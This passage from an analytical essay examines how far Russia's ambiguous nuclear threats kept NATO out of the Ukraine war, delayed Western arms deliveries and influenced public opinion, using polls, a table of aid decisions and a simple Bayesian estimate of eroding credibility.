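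The threats of 2026 have alternated with reassurances. RBC-Ukraine's *Russian officials believe Putin could launch nuclear strike on Ukraine, media reports* summarises an August Bloomberg report that more Russian officials believed Putin might at some point consider using short-range nuclear weapons as a last resort, though nothing suggested preparations. In September, Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, spoke of a "critical threat" to Russian sovereignty, a phrase from Russia's nuclear doctrine. He insisted that his warnings about nuclear weapons "are not hints", according to the German news report *Dmitri Medwedew*.

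On 1 October Putin told a conference in Moscow that ever harsher retaliation "leads to a fatal point of no return", but he did not say what Russia would do (Reuters, *Putin Says World Is Living Through Dangerous Moment*, 2026). The same day his spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that Russia had no intention of using nuclear weapons against European countries because this would contradict its doctrine (Vedomosti, *Песков*, 2026).

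On 19 November Putin, Trump and Xi Jinping reaffirmed that a nuclear war should never be fought (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting*). Their declaration did not mention Ukraine. Four days later Medvedev wrote in a law journal that Ukraine and NATO had "already created situations in which Russia considers the possibility of launching a nuclear strike". He added that Russia weighed whether its response would be proportionate to the damage it had suffered (Sanders, 2026, *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line*).

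Medvedev's article fails Perkovich's first test, because he cannot order a launch. It also undermines its own threat, because if Ukraine has already crossed the line without a nuclear response, crossing it does not by itself bring a nuclear strike. Medvedev conceded that Russia had not yet seen a "direct necessity" for one. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thinks the article was meant to make Western governments press Ukraine to stop its drone and missile attacks on Russia, according to *Кремль використовує ядерну риторику, щоб змусити Захід зупинити українські удари* (2026).

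### What the threats prevented, delayed and failed to stop

Russia's greatest apparent success is that NATO has not joined the war. *Securing Ukraine after the War* (2026) points out that NATO bombed Serbia, which had no nuclear weapons, in 1999. It judges that Russia's nuclear signalling appears to have played a significant role in keeping NATO out, though nobody can establish what the alliance would otherwise have done. The comparison is suggestive, but Serbia also had a far weaker conventional army than Russia.

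In December 2021, more than two months before Putin's warning about interference, Biden said that unilateral use of American force against a Russian invasion was "not in the cards". Russia had already made some milder nuclear remarks, which may have played a part. But the simplest explanation is that Washington did not want to fight a country with thousands of nuclear weapons, whatever Putin said about them. Bundy's existential deterrence would account for this without any threat.

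The case that Russia's nuclear threats delayed military aid to Ukraine is stronger, because some leaders cited the risk of nuclear war as their reason for withholding weapons. The German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, did so in April 2022 when he refused to send tanks.

| Western decision | Refusal or hesitation | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet-designed fighter jets | The United States rejected a Polish plan to transfer them in March 2022 | Poland and Slovakia sent some in spring 2023 |
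| German tanks | Scholz refused in April 2022 | Germany agreed in January 2023 |
| ATACMS missiles | The Biden administration was still debating them in July 2023 | Ukraine first fired them in October 2023 |
| ATACMS strikes inside Russia | Biden wrote in May 2022 that he was not enabling strikes beyond Ukraine's borders | He allowed them in November 2024 |

Fear of nuclear war was not the only cause of these delays. Scholz did not want to send tanks unless the United States did too, and the Pentagon worried about running short of ATACMS. The quotations also need care, because Biden was talking about sending planes and tanks with American crews when he used the phrase "World War III" in March 2022. Schneider writes that it was his reason for rejecting the transfer of Polish aircraft.

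The threats failed to stop the later deliveries or the attacks on Russian soil. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops invaded the Russian region of Kursk and held part of it for months. The threats also failed to make Ukraine give up the land that Putin had annexed, which fits Sechser and Fuhrmann's view that nuclear threats are poor tools for taking things from others. Ukraine's defiance also fits the condition *p* > *G* / *C*. Ukrainians were fighting for their country's existence, so they had much more to gain by defying Russia than NATO governments did by joining in, and deterring them would have required a much higher chance of nuclear use.

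### How Western publics responded

Many Americans were frightened, but most still wanted to support Ukraine. In a March 2022 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, nearly half of respondents were very concerned that Russia would target the United States with nuclear weapons. In early October, two weeks after Putin said he was not bluffing, 73% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll agreed that their country should keep supporting Ukraine despite Russia's nuclear threats. In the Estonia experiment, nuclear threats likewise frightened British respondents more than they dissuaded them.

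These polls can't measure how much the threats reduced support for Ukraine, because nobody could poll Americans who had not heard the threats. "Supporting Ukraine" can also mean anything from sending blankets to sending missiles, so someone could agree with it and still oppose the step most likely to provoke Russia, which was also roughly Biden's position.

### Whether ambiguity worked or wore out

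Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, reported in 2022 that the mainstream view in China was that Russia got what it needed without ever making an explicit threat. On this view, Russia kept NATO out of the war and slowed the arming of Ukraine by reminding everyone of its arsenal. This belief could influence what Beijing tries in a crisis of its own, though it is not evidence that the threats worked. *Russia's Catch-all Nuclear Rhetoric in Its War against Ukraine*, published by the German research institute SWP in October 2022, disputes the idea that Russia was reckless and describes a careful approach that mixed deterrence of the West with gradual pressure on Kyiv.

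Another interpretation is that the threats lost their effect through repetition. In *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater*, Desyatnikov (2026) argues that Russia's nuclear coercion had largely collapsed by late 2025, partly because its displays of new weapons showed how far the weapons fell short of its propaganda, and partly because the Trump administration did not react as Moscow had come to expect.

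A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a Western official thought in 2022 that there was a 20% chance that Putin was the sort of leader who would go nuclear over a crossed red line, and that such a leader would do so 30% of the time. After five crossings with no nuclear response, the official should lower that 20% to

0.2 × 0.7⁵ / (0.2 × 0.7⁵ + 0.8) ≈ 4%

Russia's red lines were not all equally important. Putin didn't use nuclear weapons when Germany sent tanks to Ukraine, but that is weak evidence of what he would do if he were about to lose Crimea. CSIS's *The Long Shadow* concludes that the risk of nuclear use would probably rise again if Russia suffered major defeats.

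Biden could also have approved the later deliveries while believing Putin as much as before, because the weapons were less likely to cause a Russian collapse. The estimate of up to a 50% chance of nuclear use was for the case of such a collapse. By the time Biden allowed ATACMS strikes inside Russia, the Russians had been advancing for most of a year. If the missiles raised the chance of a collapse from, say, 1% to 2%, they added at most half a percentage point to the chance of nuclear use, a quarter of the two points in the 2022 example.

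The two readings therefore conflict less than they seem to. Peace Research Center Prague concludes that Russia's signalling affected how Western governments saw the risk and what they decided, but that their careful handling of escalation limited what Russia could gain from it. These governments sent weapons in small steps, none of which would have justified a nuclear response, and Putin's vague red lines made this approach easier.

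An explicit threat might have made it harder for Germany to send tanks, but Russia did not make one, so the war offers no comparison between explicit and ambiguous threats. Putin could have said in April 2022 that he would launch a nuclear weapon if German tanks reached Ukraine. Scholz might then have kept refusing to send them after January 2023. Or he might have sent them anyway, and Putin would have had to choose between a nuclear strike over a few dozen tanks and a public retreat that his government could not explain away.
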